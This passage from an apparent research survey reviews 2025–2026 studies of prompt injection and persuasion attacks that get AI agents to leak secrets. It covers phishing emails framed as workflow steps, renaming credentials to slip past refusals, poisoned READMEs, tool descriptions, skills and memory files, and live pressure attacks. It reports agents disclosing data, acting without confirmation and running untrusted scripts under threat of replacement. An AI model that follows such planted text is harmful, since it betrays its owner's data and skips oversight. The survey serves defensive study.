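Tailoring the attack text to the user's task also had a large effect. The researchers changed up to 20% of the text, for instance to mention event details instead of content in general. The average success rate rose from 3.3% to 18.6% on a calendar task and from 6.7% to 16.7% on a food delivery task. Korgul and colleagues warn against generalising from such a small sample. But if the effect is real, it matters for packages, because a skill's author can easily tailor its text. An invoice skill normally loads when somebody wants an invoice, so its author already knows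 what the agent will be trying to do.

Models also reacted differently to the same appeal. Authority worked best on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, while social proof and consistency worked best on GPT-5. While collecting restaurant reviews, Claude Sonnet 3.7 accepted a false administrative notice that clicking was legally required, but it treated a friendly offer of a shortcut as suspicious and warned the user. Such examples call for caution, since Gemini 2.5 Flash clicked in one run and refused in another when given identical attack text.

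An attacker may not need to know each model's weaknesses. Attacks that worked on GPT-5 also worked on the other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for attacks that worked on DeepSeek-R1. Attackers could therefore develop their wording against the most resistant model and expect much of it to work on other models.

### AgentPhishing

In October 2026, *AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) tested newer models as email assistants. Each agent received a short instruction and an email, then chose an action and drafted a reply if it thought one was needed. The researchers counted an attack as detected if the agent reported, archived or ignored the email, or unsubscribed from the sender. They counted compliance if the agent chose to click a link or provide information, or if its draft reply was unsafe. The emails could not contain forged system messages or explicit commands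 to override instructions, so *AgentPhishing* is a cleaner test of persuasion than TRAP, which combined persuasion with such techniques.

One model wrote phishing emails from a set of written guidelines, and another improved the attacks by revising the guidelines after seeing how the target agent responded. Revisions were kept only if the emails remained realistic and the target did worse.

All six target agents detected every phishing email from older public collections and complied with none, but some did much worse on the optimised emails. Qwen3.7-Plus detected 92% of the emails written under the original guidelines, but it detected none of the optimised ones and complied with 83% of them. GPT-5.4 missed just over half of the emails optimised against it, though it complied with only 9%. Claude Sonnet 5 detected every email, including those optimised against the other models. An agent's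 success with familiar phishing emails therefore does not reliably predict how it will handle new ones.

Tan and colleagues analysed 180 evaluations of the optimised emails to find out which appeals were associated with failure. The agents failed to detect 51 of these attacks and complied with 21. A language model scored each email for six of Cialdini's principles, leaving out unity. The researchers then correlated the presence of each principle with each kind of failure, on a scale from −1 to 1, where zero means no association.

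Commitment and consistency had the strongest association with missed attacks (0.24). Emails using this principle usually presented the request as the next step in existing work or as something the recipient had already agreed to do. Friendly language was also associated with missed attacks (0.19). Agents missed fewer of the emails that used authority (−0.15) or urgency (−0.20).

Tan and colleagues take this to suggest that agents may recognise overt authority and urgency more easily than a request presented as the continuation of a workflow. This is plausible because security advice has long treated urgent demands from supposed superiors as warning signs, and models have presumably learned from that advice. A request that follows on from earlier work lacks such an obvious sign, since much honest office email takes the same form.

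The associations are weaker for compliance, which is closer to a leak than a missed attack is. Commitment and consistency had a correlation of 0.14 with compliance. With 180 evaluations, correlations between about -0.15 and 0.15 could easily arise by chance, and none of the reported correlations with compliance is clearly outside that range. Friendliness was linked to missed attacks but had almost no association with compliance.

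Tan and colleagues warn that the correlations do not show that any principle causes an agent to fail, partly because the study pooled emails aimed at different agents. The guidelines that evolved against Qwen3.7-Plus had several rules for making a request look like a continuation of earlier work, whereas those for Claude Sonnet 5 had one sentence on the subject. Part of the correlation may therefore reflect a difference in how vulnerable the agents were.

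The researchers used the correlations to write a single set of guidelines for attacking any agent. They then ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one ingredient to see what changes, which comes closer to showing cause than the correlations do. On two agents, they tested the original guidelines, a version without the workflow framing, and a version that replaced that framing with authority and urgency.

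| Guidelines for the emails | Gemini 3.5 Flash: detected / complied | GPT-5.4: detected / complied |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 67% / 8% | 25% / 17% |
| Workflow framing removed | 92% / 8% | 58% / 0% |
| Workflow framing replaced with authority and urgency | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |

The percentages correspond to about 12 phishing emails per condition. GPT-5.4 detected three emails with the workflow framing and all 12 when authority and urgency replaced it, a difference that is very unlikely to be chance. The changes in compliance amount to one or two emails and show little. Each version of the guidelines also produced a new set of emails, which may have differed in other ways. The authors acknowledge that the ablation covers only two agents and does not isolate every principle. The ablation still supports the workflow idea better than the correlations do.

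The agent probably matters more than the framing. The researchers tried the general guidelines on nine more agents. Four of them (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen-Turbo and Qwen-Max) each detected fewer than 10% of the attacks and complied with 45% to 91%. The other five, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, detected at least 91%. GPT-5.6 caught every attack, but it also wrongly reported five of the nine harmless emails.

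Pressure may still work in other settings. *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a study by the company AE Studio in which coding agents ran untrusted scripts twice as often after being told they would be replaced if they failed. Agents also gave up secret keys when others offered to help them. Threats were among the weaker techniques in the 2024 chatbot study, but that study paired them with openly harmful requests. The threat of replacement gave the coding agents a reason to finish their assigned work, and running a script could look like a way to do that.

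### The Cursor demonstration

The security vendor Zenity has shown how relabelling secret data can get past a refusal. It demonstrated that an attack is possible but did not run a controlled experiment to measure how often it succeeds. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* (August 2025) describes an attack on the code editor Cursor when a developer has connected it to the issue tracker Jira. Some companies automatically turn customers' support emails into Jira tickets, so an outsider can write text that Cursor will read.

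In its first ticket, Zenity asked for the API keys (credentials that give programs access to a service) stored in a code project. Cursor refused, citing good security practice. Zenity then made much the same request in a second ticket, but used the name of an everyday object instead of mentioning keys. Cursor searched the project and found a login token.

Zenity then tried to reach dummy cloud credentials stored elsewhere on the computer. After several refusals, it succeeded with an encoded ticket that presented the search as troubleshooting. The ticket again gave the credentials a harmless name and told the agent to include them in the address of a web page that supposedly held debugging information. Cursor prepared the web request but didn't send it, because the tester had switched off the setting that lets Cursor act without approval. According to Zenity Labs, the credentials would have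 left the machine if the setting had been on.

Willison, who has no stake in Zenity's products, explains that models often refuse instructions to steal keys but are less likely to object to a request for an innocently named item that matches a key's format. He writes that Cursor will follow the ticket's instructions "at least some of the time". Cursor's developers told Zenity that the problem was known and advised users to review the outside connections they install.

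Zenity's original account mentions the renamed objects and the troubleshooting request, but not the treasure hunt that Bargury later described. Zenity did use a treasure hunt in its attack on Comet, a browser with a built-in agent. According to the security vendor Adversa AI, a malicious calendar invitation led Comet to a page that presented searching the user's files as a game and avoided words such as "passwords".

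The first Cursor test only loosely fits Zenity's description of these attacks as persuasion. The successful ticket hid the fact that the item was a secret, so the agent didn't apply its rule against revealing credentials; it didn't give the agent a better reason to reveal one. The troubleshooting ticket did give a reason, the needs of the task, but it also changed the encoding and the names, so the demonstration can't show how much the reason contributed.

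### What these studies can't show about packages

The workflow finding is hard to apply directly to skills, because an agent has to follow a skill to get any use from it. The sender of a phishing email has to pretend that the request belongs to an existing process, and an agent might check that claim against earlier messages. In a skill, the text defines the process. In the invoice example, registration is the next step because SKILL.md lists it there. The framing that did best in AgentPhishing may therefore be even more effective in a skill, but these experiments did not test that.

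The experiments also did not measure whether agents leaked data. TRAP counted clicks on a link or button, regardless of what the agent did next. Korgul and colleagues defend this measure by arguing that the attacker controls everything the agent sees after the click. They cite another researcher's demonstration in which a planted instruction led ChatGPT's web agent to leak private data. But an agent that follows a link may still refuse to hand over a password. AgentPhishing comes closer because many of its emails asked for credentials, but it scored only chosen actions and draft replies, and no data left the agent. At least 30 of the 51 attacks that went unrecognised did not lead to compliance, so an agent that fails to recognise an attack does not necessarily carry it out.

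A direct test would use one skill with one request for private data and vary only the reason given, including a version with no reason. The agent would have access to a planted secret, and researchers would monitor network traffic to see whether the agent sent the secret out. Experiments with tools that present private data as a required input come closer to this design.

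## Experiments with tools, skills and documentation that ask for data

In 2026 several research teams put an attacker's text in a README, a tool description or a SKILL.md file, where a package would carry it. Agents often complied, and where researchers monitored the receiving server, they often saw private data arrive. The main success rates run from 22% to 85%, but they are hard to compare because the teams used different models and defined success differently.

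### Instructions in README files

Kao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *You Told Me to Do It*, tested how the wording of a request for private data affects whether an agent leaks it. They collected 500 README files from real software projects, a set they call ReadSecBench, and inserted instructions to send a private file to an outsider. The attacker in their threat model can publish or edit documentation but can't see or control the victim's agent. They tested Anthropic's computer-use agent running Claude Sonnet 3.7, with access to a terminal, files and the network. Each experiment used three random samples of 200 files, and an attack counted as successful only if the private data went to an external server. Success rates reached 85%.

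Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* reports compliance rates of about 84% for direct commands and about 91% for instructions placed two links away from the README. Each figure applies to one condition, so together they aren't the range of a general compliance rate. The 84% is consistent with the paper, but the 91% is higher than the 85% maximum in the paper's abstract and conclusion. That maximum isn't strict, since a small table in the paper includes conditions in which all seven attempts succeeded. Help Net Security also mentions models from several providers, but the main data-transfer experiments used only Claude Sonnet 3.7.

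Kao and colleagues compared four phrasings: a plain order, a suggestion, a request on behalf of the team and a statement of company policy. The plain order worked best. Suggestions produced more refusals, and the agent sometimes skipped the step because it looked optional. The team and policy versions fell in between, so appeals to membership and authority did worse than giving no reason. However, every instruction appeared in the setup or requirements section, which already implied that the installation needed it, so an explicit reason may have been unnecessary.

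Whether the agent leaked the data depended on the method of sending, even though the same data was at risk each time. When the instruction was in the README itself, the agent uploaded the file to an online drive in six of seven attempts and copied it to a remote machine in six of seven, but emailed it in only one. Kao and colleagues suggest that agents have learned to treat email as risky without applying the same caution to file transfers.

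Moving the upload instruction to a linked page raised success to seven of seven when the page was one or two links away, but success fell to three of seven at four links. The researchers recommend that agents follow at most one level of links. Their results give that rule little support, because it would still allow two of the most successful placements.

A second experiment tested other models in a simulation. An attack counted as successful if the agent called a function that would have leaked data, whether or not any data could leave. Success rates ranged from 46% to 79% across four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 150 trials each. The attack also led OpenDevin, an open-source coding agent, to find the file and issue the correct transfer command, but no data leaked because its sandbox blocked outgoing traffic.

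Fifteen university participants each reviewed three READMEs, and none identified the inserted instructions as an attack. The researchers had asked them to improve the documents' clarity, not to look for security problems, so the result applies to casual reading. Of the models asked to judge whether a README was safe, the best flagged 90% of files with an inserted instruction but only 30% when the instruction was behind a link.

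### Tool descriptions that make context look necessary

An attacker can also obtain private data without ordering the agent to send anything. Jia, Wang and colleagues demonstrated this in *ContextLeak* (August 2026) with tools whose only harmful parts are the name and description. The attacker publishes such a tool, and a user installs it. The attacker knows which agent software the user runs but not which model, and can't see the user's requests or other tools. The attack targets the agent's working context, meaning the user's prompt, the conversation history or the list of installed tools.

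For this kind of leak to occur, the agent has to choose the tool, pass the context to it as input, and run code that forwards the input to the attacker. Jia and colleagues concentrated on the first two steps. The tool's description first presents it as the normal starting point for a class of tasks, so the agent prefers it to competing tools. The description then implies that the tool needs complete input to give a correct result, so including the private context seems necessary.

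An agent calls a tool by filling in inputs that the tool's author has defined. A model trained to make complete and accurate calls tends to supply whatever is described as required. The description doesn't have to mention sending data anywhere, because anyone who controls the tool's code receives the inputs. In the invoice example, the author of a formatting tool could describe the whole conversation as necessary for an accurate invoice. The agent would then disclose the conversation by using the tool, and a filter that looks for suspicious instructions would find only the description of an input.

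The researchers used a small language model to write the names and descriptions, and trained it by trial and error on 800 simulated users. A candidate scored zero if the agent ignored the tool. If the agent chose it, the candidate scored between one and two, depending mainly on how closely the input matched the private context. To evaluate the finished attacks, the researchers measured the match as

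score = 1 − *d* / *L*

where *d* is the number of tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the input into the true context, and *L* is the length of the longer text. A perfect copy scores 1.

They then tested the attack on 200 new simulated users. When the target was the conversation history and the agent used Qwen-3-8B, the model the attack had trained against, it chose the malicious tool for 89% of users. The average score for the history it passed on was 0.85. ToolHijacker, an earlier attack designed only to get a tool chosen, had a similar selection rate (83%) but scored only 0.54. An agent can therefore choose a malicious tool without leaking everything, and the part of the description about the inputs seems to have a separate effect on how much it leaks.

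The attack also worked on models that were not used to train it. Agents running GPT-5.1 chose the tool for 67% of users when the attack targeted the conversation history, with a score of 0.91. The attack did about as well or better when it targeted the user's prompt, but those results are less alarming because many legitimate tools need the prompt, while few need the whole conversation or a list of the user's other tools.

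The most realistic test used Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a choice of 20 tools. The agent chose the malicious one in 22 of 100 cases and then passed on most of the conversation history, with a score of 0.77. This result doesn't fit well with Jia and colleagues' suggestion that more capable models may be more vulnerable because they follow tool descriptions better, although the larger number of competing tools probably accounts for some of the difference. The simulated users in the attack's training had only three to five honest tools each. When the target was the tool list, the attack grew gradually weaker as that number rose.

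The tools in these experiments ran harmless placeholder code, so no data reached an outsider. The figures measure what the agent disclosed to the tool. Real malicious code could forward that input without any further decision by the model, so compliance here is closer to an actual leak than in the README simulation.

Existing defences gave little usable protection. Four detectors missed at least 97% of the malicious descriptions. Two versions of Llama-3-8B trained to resist prompt injection chose the malicious tool for 6% of users when the attack targeted the history, compared with 67% for the ordinary version. But the ordinary version picked the correct tool only 18% of the time even without an attack, and the hardened versions did slightly worse, so the test is weak evidence about agents that people would want to use. Jia and colleagues suggest checking inputs for sensitive context before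 each call, but note that strict checks would also block legitimate uses.

### Skills without a payload

A skill can lead an agent to write a program that leaks data. In *Exploiting LLM Agent Supply Chains via Payload-less Skills* (May 2026), Liu, Hu and colleagues tested skills that contain only prose. The text presents the transfer of data as a compliance rule or a routine part of monitoring, and describes the data in vague administrative terms. To follow the instructions, the agent has to work out which data the text refers to, then write and run a short program that collects it and sends it out. The target was the computer's environment variables, which often include access keys.

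In the threat model, the user has already installed the skill and the agent has loaded it. The researchers paired each of six skills aimed at leaking data with 50 ordinary programming tasks, which gave 300 cases for every combination of agent and model. They counted a leak as full only when their test server received the exact secrets. In a partial leak, the agent contacted the server but sent harmless or incomplete data, such as the machine's name and operating system.

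| Model | OpenClaw: full / partial | Claude Code: full / partial | Codex: full / partial |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 65% / 30% | 44% / 11% | 78% / 19% |
| GLM-5 | 57% / 36% | 38% / 17% | 63% / 20% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 28% / 53% | 42% / 44% | 38% / 49% |

Liu and colleagues find it paradoxical that GPT-5.4 mini, which they regard as well aligned, leaked the most secrets, and they attribute this to its training to follow rules. The partial leaks suggest a simpler explanation, that the models differed more in competence than in obedience. Full and partial leaks combined, in which the agent contacted the server, made up about 82% of cases with GPT-5.4 mini, 77% with GLM-5 and 85% with MiniMax-M2.7. MiniMax followed the skill just as readily but was worse at working out which data to send. Three models are too few to confirm this explanation.

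The study shows that prose alone can lead an agent to actually transfer secrets. It doesn't show that the appeal to compliance was responsible, because the researchers did not measure leaks from the same skill without that appeal. Small changes in wording can matter, though. In a related attack that aimed to run an outsider's code, the researchers took 60 cases in which skills had failed with GLM-5 and automatically rewrote the skills. The first rewrite succeeded in 32% of those cases, but by the third the rate had fallen to 5% as the model began to refuse.

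Two scanners detected none of the original skills, which is unsurprising because such tools mostly look for code and known patterns. The researchers did not test limits on outgoing traffic and acknowledge that a company's firewall might stop the transfer. Many people who run OpenClaw on their own computers have no such protection.

### How agent software directs the model to a skill

Part of a skill's influence comes from the software that loads it. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (September 2026) examines what Wang, Zhang and colleagues call chains of trust. A user gives an agent authority, the agent's software presents a skill to the model as guidance, and the skill's author can then influence how the agent uses that authority. The attacker in this setting controls only the contents of a published skill.

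The testing system TrustProbe searched the source code of 11 open-source agents for routes from a skill's text to sensitive operations, such as reading files or running commands. It then generated skills with a unique marker and revised those that failed. A flaw counted only if the marker reached the sensitive operation and separate evidence confirmed a harmful effect. All 11 agents ran on deepseek-v4-flash. TrustProbe examined 1,566 routes and verified 104 flaws. Of these, 27 disclosed files and five sent network requests to an address in the skill. Most of the others ran commands or altered files.

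These numbers show how many routes an attacker could use, not how often one attempt would succeed. A disclosure could also be counted when a file's contents only appeared in the agent's conversation, in which case an attacker would still need a way to get them out.

Wang and colleagues then removed the skills and pasted the same instructions into an ordinary user message. Only 33 of the 104 flaws reappeared, even though a user's message normally outranks a third party's text. In OpenClaw, only one of 24 reappeared. Its system prompt lists the installed skills under a mandatory heading and directs the model to read and follow any that match the task, while a pasted message has no such introduction. Using the execution records, the researchers linked the absence of the other flaws to changes in the agent's route or in the details of its actions, not to refusals.

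The comparison probably exaggerates the effect. Every flaw in the set had already succeeded at least once as a skill, and agents vary from run to run, so some would have failed on a second attempt in any form. The researchers did not report rerunning the skill versions for comparison. Still, OpenClaw's results were very different from those of Pochi, where nine of 13 flaws reappeared, and this is consistent with the researchers' account of how the software presents skills.

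Approval settings helped, but unevenly. Eight agents had settings that could restrict their actions. Under the strictest usable settings, 31 of the 89 flaws in those agents remained. None remained in three of the agents, but 22 of 24 remained in OpenClaw. File disclosure was the hardest to prevent, with 14 of 20 flaws remaining, because many policies treat reading a file as harmless. In nine of the 31 cases, the policy covered the action but the software never checked the policy.

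The study's most revealing result for persuasive packages came from attacks that used almost no persuasion. The researchers took 15 real skills that already contacted outside services and changed an address or a command to point to their own listener. They added no instructions, and in ten cases they changed at most two lines. The listener received a full set of credentials in one case and a complete document in another. All 15 attacks succeeded, but the researchers chose skills that suited this treatment, so the result doesn't give a success rate. The cases do confirm the difficulty in the invoice example, where the same step is routine or harmful depending on who receives the data.

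### Direct orders and requests that look like part of the task

Direct orders worked best in the README experiment, but *SkillJect* (2026) reports that they failed in skills. Its simplest attack, which put openly malicious instructions in SKILL.md, had a 0.0% success rate on Claude Code across four models and every category of harm. Automatically refined versions, which hid the harmful action in an accompanying script, did succeed, though less often on Claude Sonnet 4.6 than on the other models.

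The two results are compatible because "direct" means something different in each. In the README experiment, the instruction was a direct command to carry out a step that looked like part of installation. In *SkillJect*, the instructions were direct about the harm. An agent can obey a firm instruction but reject one that is plainly malicious. The payload-less skills fit this pattern because they present the transfer as mandatory but describe the secret data in bland terms.

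*ContextLeak* also tested a rival attack that inserted explicit commands to ignore the other tools. Agents chose that attack's tool for only 11% to 15% of users, compared with 86% to 89% or more when the description made the tool seem necessary. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the commands came from a fixed template, while the descriptions were refined through long training. Another rival attack, which combined open manipulation with heavy optimisation, reached 71% to 82%. Refinement therefore explains much of the gap, and the absence of an explicit order perhaps explains a smaller part.

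Even instructions with obviously harmful effects can succeed if they look like good practice. *Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tested 202 combinations of an injected instruction and a user's task on agents such as Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex CLI. No agent should ever follow some of these instructions, such as one that presented encrypting the user's files as a security procedure. For most models, more than half of the instructions in this group succeeded at least once in five runs with varied skills and tasks. The highest attack success rate in the study was about 80%.

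Other instructions in *Skill-Inject*, such as backing up each edited document to a central server, were harmful only in some contexts. The researchers tested these with a policy that approved the action, with one that prohibited it, and with no policy. Making the backup was correct under the first policy and a clear failure under the second. Schmotz and colleagues regard the right response without a policy as ambiguous, since an agent that refuses every such step would be of little use. This test is fairer than counting every transfer as a failure, and a single success rate for "leaking" can mislead because it doesn't separate these cases.

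A false obstacle can also make disclosure look necessary. In an example from *INFUSE* (2026), GPT-4o-mini was repairing insecure encryption in a software project when a planted message appeared in a command's output. According to the message, the agent had to check the project's cloud credentials before it could continue, and the agent exposed them. In another run, an agent noted in its reasoning that an instruction had been planted and carried on with its work.

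Together, the experiments suggest that a request works best when it is worded as a firm instruction and the data it asks for seems ordinary. This agrees with AgentPhishing's finding that requests framed as part of a workflow are harder to detect. But no study varied the firmness of the instruction separately from how obvious the harm was, so their relative importance is unknown.

### Compliance and actual transfer

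The studies differ most in what they accepted as evidence of a leak.

| Study | Agents and models | Trials | Main result | Evidence of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kao and colleagues, main test | Computer-use agent, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Three samples of 200 READMEs | Up to 85% | Private data went to an external server |
| Kao and colleagues, simulation | Four models | 150 per model | 46–79% | Agent called a function that would leak data |
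| Jia and colleagues, realistic test | Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 22% | Agent chose the tool; the input was then compared with the history |
| Liu and colleagues | Three agents, three models | 300 per combination | 28–78% | Test server received the exact secrets |
| Wang and colleagues, altered skills | Three agents, deepseek-v4-flash | 15 selected skills | No rate | Outcomes varied; some data reached the researchers' listener |
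| Schmotz and colleagues | Several coding agents | 202 instruction–task pairs | Up to 80% | Agent carried out the injected instruction |

Only the main README test and the payload-less study report how often attacks actually transferred private data. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) tests poisoned code repositories with a similarly concrete goal, getting a fixed system file sent to a server the researchers control. But its attack relies on a ready-made command, so it tests whether an agent will run hostile code more than whether text can persuade it to disclose something.

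Most of these rates also apply only once the package is in use. The payload-less study assumes that the agent has loaded the skill, and *ContextLeak* assumes that the user has installed the tool. In practice, an attacker's package may first have to compete with thousands of others. *Surviving the Router* (2026) includes this step in its 75-task benchmark, where a poisoned skill must be selected from a pool of about 80,000 before it can affect a task. Its attacks then depend on a helper script, so they combine text and code. The chance that a persuasive skill would leak a particular user's data is the chance that the agent loads the skill multiplied by the chance that the agent then complies, and the high percentages above measure only the second.

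All the success rates in the table come from models released before late 2026. Claude Sonnet 3.7 dates from early 2025, and the payload-less study used models from the first half of 2026. Newer models may well resist better, as Anthropic's August test suggests, where none of 720 injection attempts succeeded. But resistance to injected text may not carry over fully to a skill or a required input, since an agent has to follow both to do its job.

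## Experiments on an agent's stored identity, memory and loyalties

The packages in those experiments made a request for data look like part of the current task. An attacker can also change what an agent already assumes when a task begins, such as who its owner is, whom the owner trusts and how the agent should behave. Researchers have obtained data from live agents by planting false information and by pressing them for help. There is far less evidence that an agent will give up data because a text appeals to its independence or sense of self.

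### Four routes to the data

Accounts of identity attacks often run together four methods. In the invoice example, they would work like this:

- Altering an identity file: the attacker adds a rule to SOUL.md, so that in later sessions the agent completes administrative steps without asking the bookkeeper.
- Planting a false memory: the attacker gets the agent to record that the bookkeeper always registers customers with the remote service.
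- Impersonating the owner: the attacker sends a message that seems to come from the bookkeeper and asks for the customer list.
- Appealing to the agent itself: the attacker's text tells the agent that it is independent of the bookkeeper, that its conscience requires it to share the data, or that sharing will help it continue to exist.

A false memory, an impersonated owner or, usually, an altered identity file misleads the agent about what its owner wants, so it could fool even a perfectly loyal agent. An appeal to independence or conscience succeeds only if the agent puts something else above its owner's wishes. Evidence that agents believe false records therefore doesn't show that they respond to such appeals.

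### Poisoned files on a live OpenClaw agent

The most direct test of stored files dates from April 2026. In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), who are not the TrustProbe team, ran OpenClaw on a Mac Mini with access to Gmail, the payment service Stripe and local files. They owned all the accounts and kept Stripe in test mode, but the agent could send real emails and upload real files.

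They divide an agent's stored state into three parts. Capability consists of the agent's skills. Identity covers the agent's persona, values and operating rules, as well as its owner's profile, so it includes SOUL.md, AGENTS.md and USER.md. Knowledge is what the agent has learned about facts and habits, which OpenClaw keeps in MEMORY.md. Identity is broad enough that a false contact in the owner's profile counts as an identity attack, although it is unrelated to the agent's own nature and works much like a false memory.

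Each attack had two phases. In the injection phase, the researchers planted harmful content, either by prompting the agent to update its own files or by installing a skill. In the trigger phase, a later request led the agent to act on it. The phases took place in separate sessions, except in a group of attacks that planted false context earlier in the same conversation.

Six of the 12 scenarios involved leaking login credentials, customer records, the owner's location, a passport scan, work emails or psychiatric notes. The other six involved actions that are hard to undo, such as issuing refunds, sending false emails in the owner's name and deleting files. The researchers tested each model on 12 cases without poisoning and 76 with it, and ran the whole set five times. An attack counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action without asking for confirmation.

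| Part poisoned | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 25.0% | 36.7% | 26.7% |
| Identity | 33.1% | 63.1% | 75.4% | 85.4% |
| Capability | 55.4% | 57.7% | 71.5% | 88.5% |
| Knowledge | 44.2% | 80.8% | 83.3% | 89.2% |

On average, poisoning raised the attack success rate from 24.6% to between 64% and 74%, depending on which part of the stored state was poisoned. Half the scenarios involved harms other than leaks, so these figures aren't leak rates. The identity figures also pool 26 cases across four files, so they don't show the effect of changing SOUL.md alone.

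Three of the models accepted at least 98% of the false entries for MEMORY.md, and Opus 4.6 accepted 75%. For changes to identity files, acceptance rates ranged from 65.4% for Opus 4.6 to 96.2% for GPT-5.4. But the prompts reached the agent through Telegram, a channel that OpenClaw owners use to give instructions. A package's author usually can't use that channel, so these rates may overstate how easily a package could make the same changes.

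The capability row combines two very different attacks. Hidden scripts succeeded in 77% to 100% of cases. Instructions written into SKILL.md succeeded in 75% of cases with Sonnet 4.5, 40% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 35% with GPT-5.4 and 3.3% with Opus 4.6. These lower rates seem to conflict with the results for payload-less skills, which often obtained secrets through prose alone. One likely reason is that the payload-less skills presented sending the secrets as a rule of the task, whereas Wang and colleagues describe their instructions as out of place in the skill. The two studies also used different models.

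Opus 4.6 was much less cautious about its own memory, acting on false entries already in MEMORY.md in 80% of cases. The comparison with 3.3% is loose because the two kinds of attack were worded differently, but it suggests that a package might do more harm by adding a line to the agent's memory than by requesting data directly. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a similar method, in which a skill writes to the instruction files that an agent reads at startup. The agent can't tell the skill's entry from one its user wrote, and the entry usually remains after the user removes the skill.

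### The planted backup address

In one leak scenario, a stored entry makes a transfer of credentials look authorised. The attacker first gets the agent to record a web address in USER.md as the owner's backup location. The entry contains no instruction and has no immediate effect. In a later session, OpenClaw loads USER.md as usual, and the agent receives a request to sync the owner's API configuration to the backup location. The agent looks up the address and uploads the credentials to the attacker's server.

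The request supplies the action and the profile supplies the recipient, and neither looks suspicious by itself. Wang and colleagues explain that the agent still treats the credentials as sensitive but considers the destination approved. The attacker therefore doesn't have to convince the agent that leaking credentials is acceptable. The attack is a version of Hardy's confused deputy, because the agent applies the owner's general permission to make backups to an address the owner never chose.

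The researchers report that the agent refused before they planted the entry. However, the entry's effect may come partly from supplying an address the agent lacked, and not only from trust. Without the entry, "my backup location" refers to nothing in the profile, so the agent might have had to ask for an address, and the researchers count any such question as a successful defence.

A false address is also harder to check than a false event. In another scenario, the attacker recorded an invented habit of issuing refunds, and the agent then refunded a batch of payments without asking. An agent could check that habit against the payment history, but a preference for one backup address may have no record outside the profile, so the agent would have to ask the owner. Locking the files isn't a simple solution because it also blocked most legitimate updates.

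### How long a false memory lasts

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tested a form of access more realistic for an outsider. They added a malicious instruction to a single tool result, then gave the agent ordinary tasks in new sessions. In their opening example, which is close to the invoice case, an email misstates the user's preferences so that the agent forwards outgoing invoices to another address. Without memory, the agent might leak one invoice, but if it stores the false preference, it could forward all later ones too.

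For this to work, the memory system has to store the instruction and retrieve it during a later task, and the agent has to follow it. The researchers tested five memory systems with GPT-5.6 Luna. Four of them stored some version of the instruction in at least about 98% of runs, and the fifth, Mem0, did so in 61%. Retrieval varied more, from 33% to 90% of later tasks. When the memory system retrieved the instruction, the agent followed it between 14% and 24% of the time.

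In 15% to 46% of runs, the attacker's aim succeeded in at least one later task. After the researchers automatically refined the wording for each memory system, the range rose to 30–71%. The attacker had a different aim in each of the benchmark's four kinds of work, so these figures measure how often agents obeyed planted instructions in general, not how often they leaked data.

An agent with a long history was harder to influence. An agent whose memory already held about 48 harmless conversations carried out the attacker's aim in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and the attack never succeeded when the agent used the memory system Letta. But with another memory system, Memora, the attack still succeeded at least once in 45% of runs. A low rate per task can therefore add up over long use, which matters if the attacker needs only one leak.

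A false memory can also lead an agent to create real evidence for it. If an agent forwards an invoice because of a false preference, it may store a record of doing so, which adds a real precedent to its memory alongside the false preference. Yang and colleagues suggest that several such entries could make the instruction look like established practice. TRAP's appeals to consistency relied on a similar history, but in this case the agent did take some of the recorded actions.

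Commercial assistants have the same weakness. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that outside content led ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to save invented facts about a user, which could influence how the assistants later used tools. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) found in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that agents designed to write and retrieve memories more aggressively were easier to exploit.

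### What an identity file can change

An identity file can make an agent less cautious without containing anything false. In *CONTRA*, Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2026) looked for harmless-looking changes to OpenClaw's configuration files that would cause an agent to take harmful actions nobody had requested. Their scenario has no attacker, since an owner could make such changes while personalising the agent.

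In one example, the search added two principles about being proactive and reducing friction to SOUL.md. These made asking for confirmation seem unnecessary. The search also added a recurring task to look for missing tools. The agent then installed software packages without asking. With a skill for the messaging service Slack, the search found a way to make the agent post private messages in public channels.

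The search succeeded for 39.2% of 1,590 harmful actions across 473 popular skills, with Gemma4-31b as the main model. It could try up to 125 configurations and stopped at the first success, so the result is the share of actions that some configuration can produce, not the chance that a particular edit will cause harm. No private messages leaked, because all the tools were simulated.

Changing the identity file alone was seldom enough, since changing just one file produced the target action in only 8.3% of cases. Of the successful configurations, 68.7% changed HEARTBEAT.md, a list of tasks that OpenClaw runs at intervals without a new request. In the software example, the change to SOUL.md made the agent less likely to ask first, and HEARTBEAT.md specified the action. A malicious skill could perhaps specify the action instead, but Nöther and colleagues used existing skills without altering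 them.

### Pressure and impersonation against live agents

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks by people who spoke to agents directly. Over two weeks in early 2026, twenty AI researchers tried to break OpenClaw agents that had email accounts, stored memory, access to the chat service Discord and control of their own virtual machines. The agents Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn ran on Kimi K2.5, and Doug and Mira ran on Claude Opus 4.6.

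Ash disclosed a large amount of email to a researcher who had no right to it. The exchange began with a message lost to a technical fault. The researcher rejected Ash's suggested fixes, accused it of a privacy breach and said time was running out. He then asked for a list of recent emails in a precise format. Ash sent him 124 records with senders and subject lines. After another request, it sent the full text of nine emails unrelated to him.

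Jarvis's refusals depended more on how a request named the data than on what the data was. The researchers had planted a Social Security number, bank details and medical information in the mailbox of Jarvis's owner. Jarvis refused a direct request for the number. But when an outsider mentioned the owner by name, claimed an urgent deadline and asked for the emails, Jarvis handed them over with the number still visible. Cursor failed in a similar way when Zenity stopped describing the secret it wanted as a secret.

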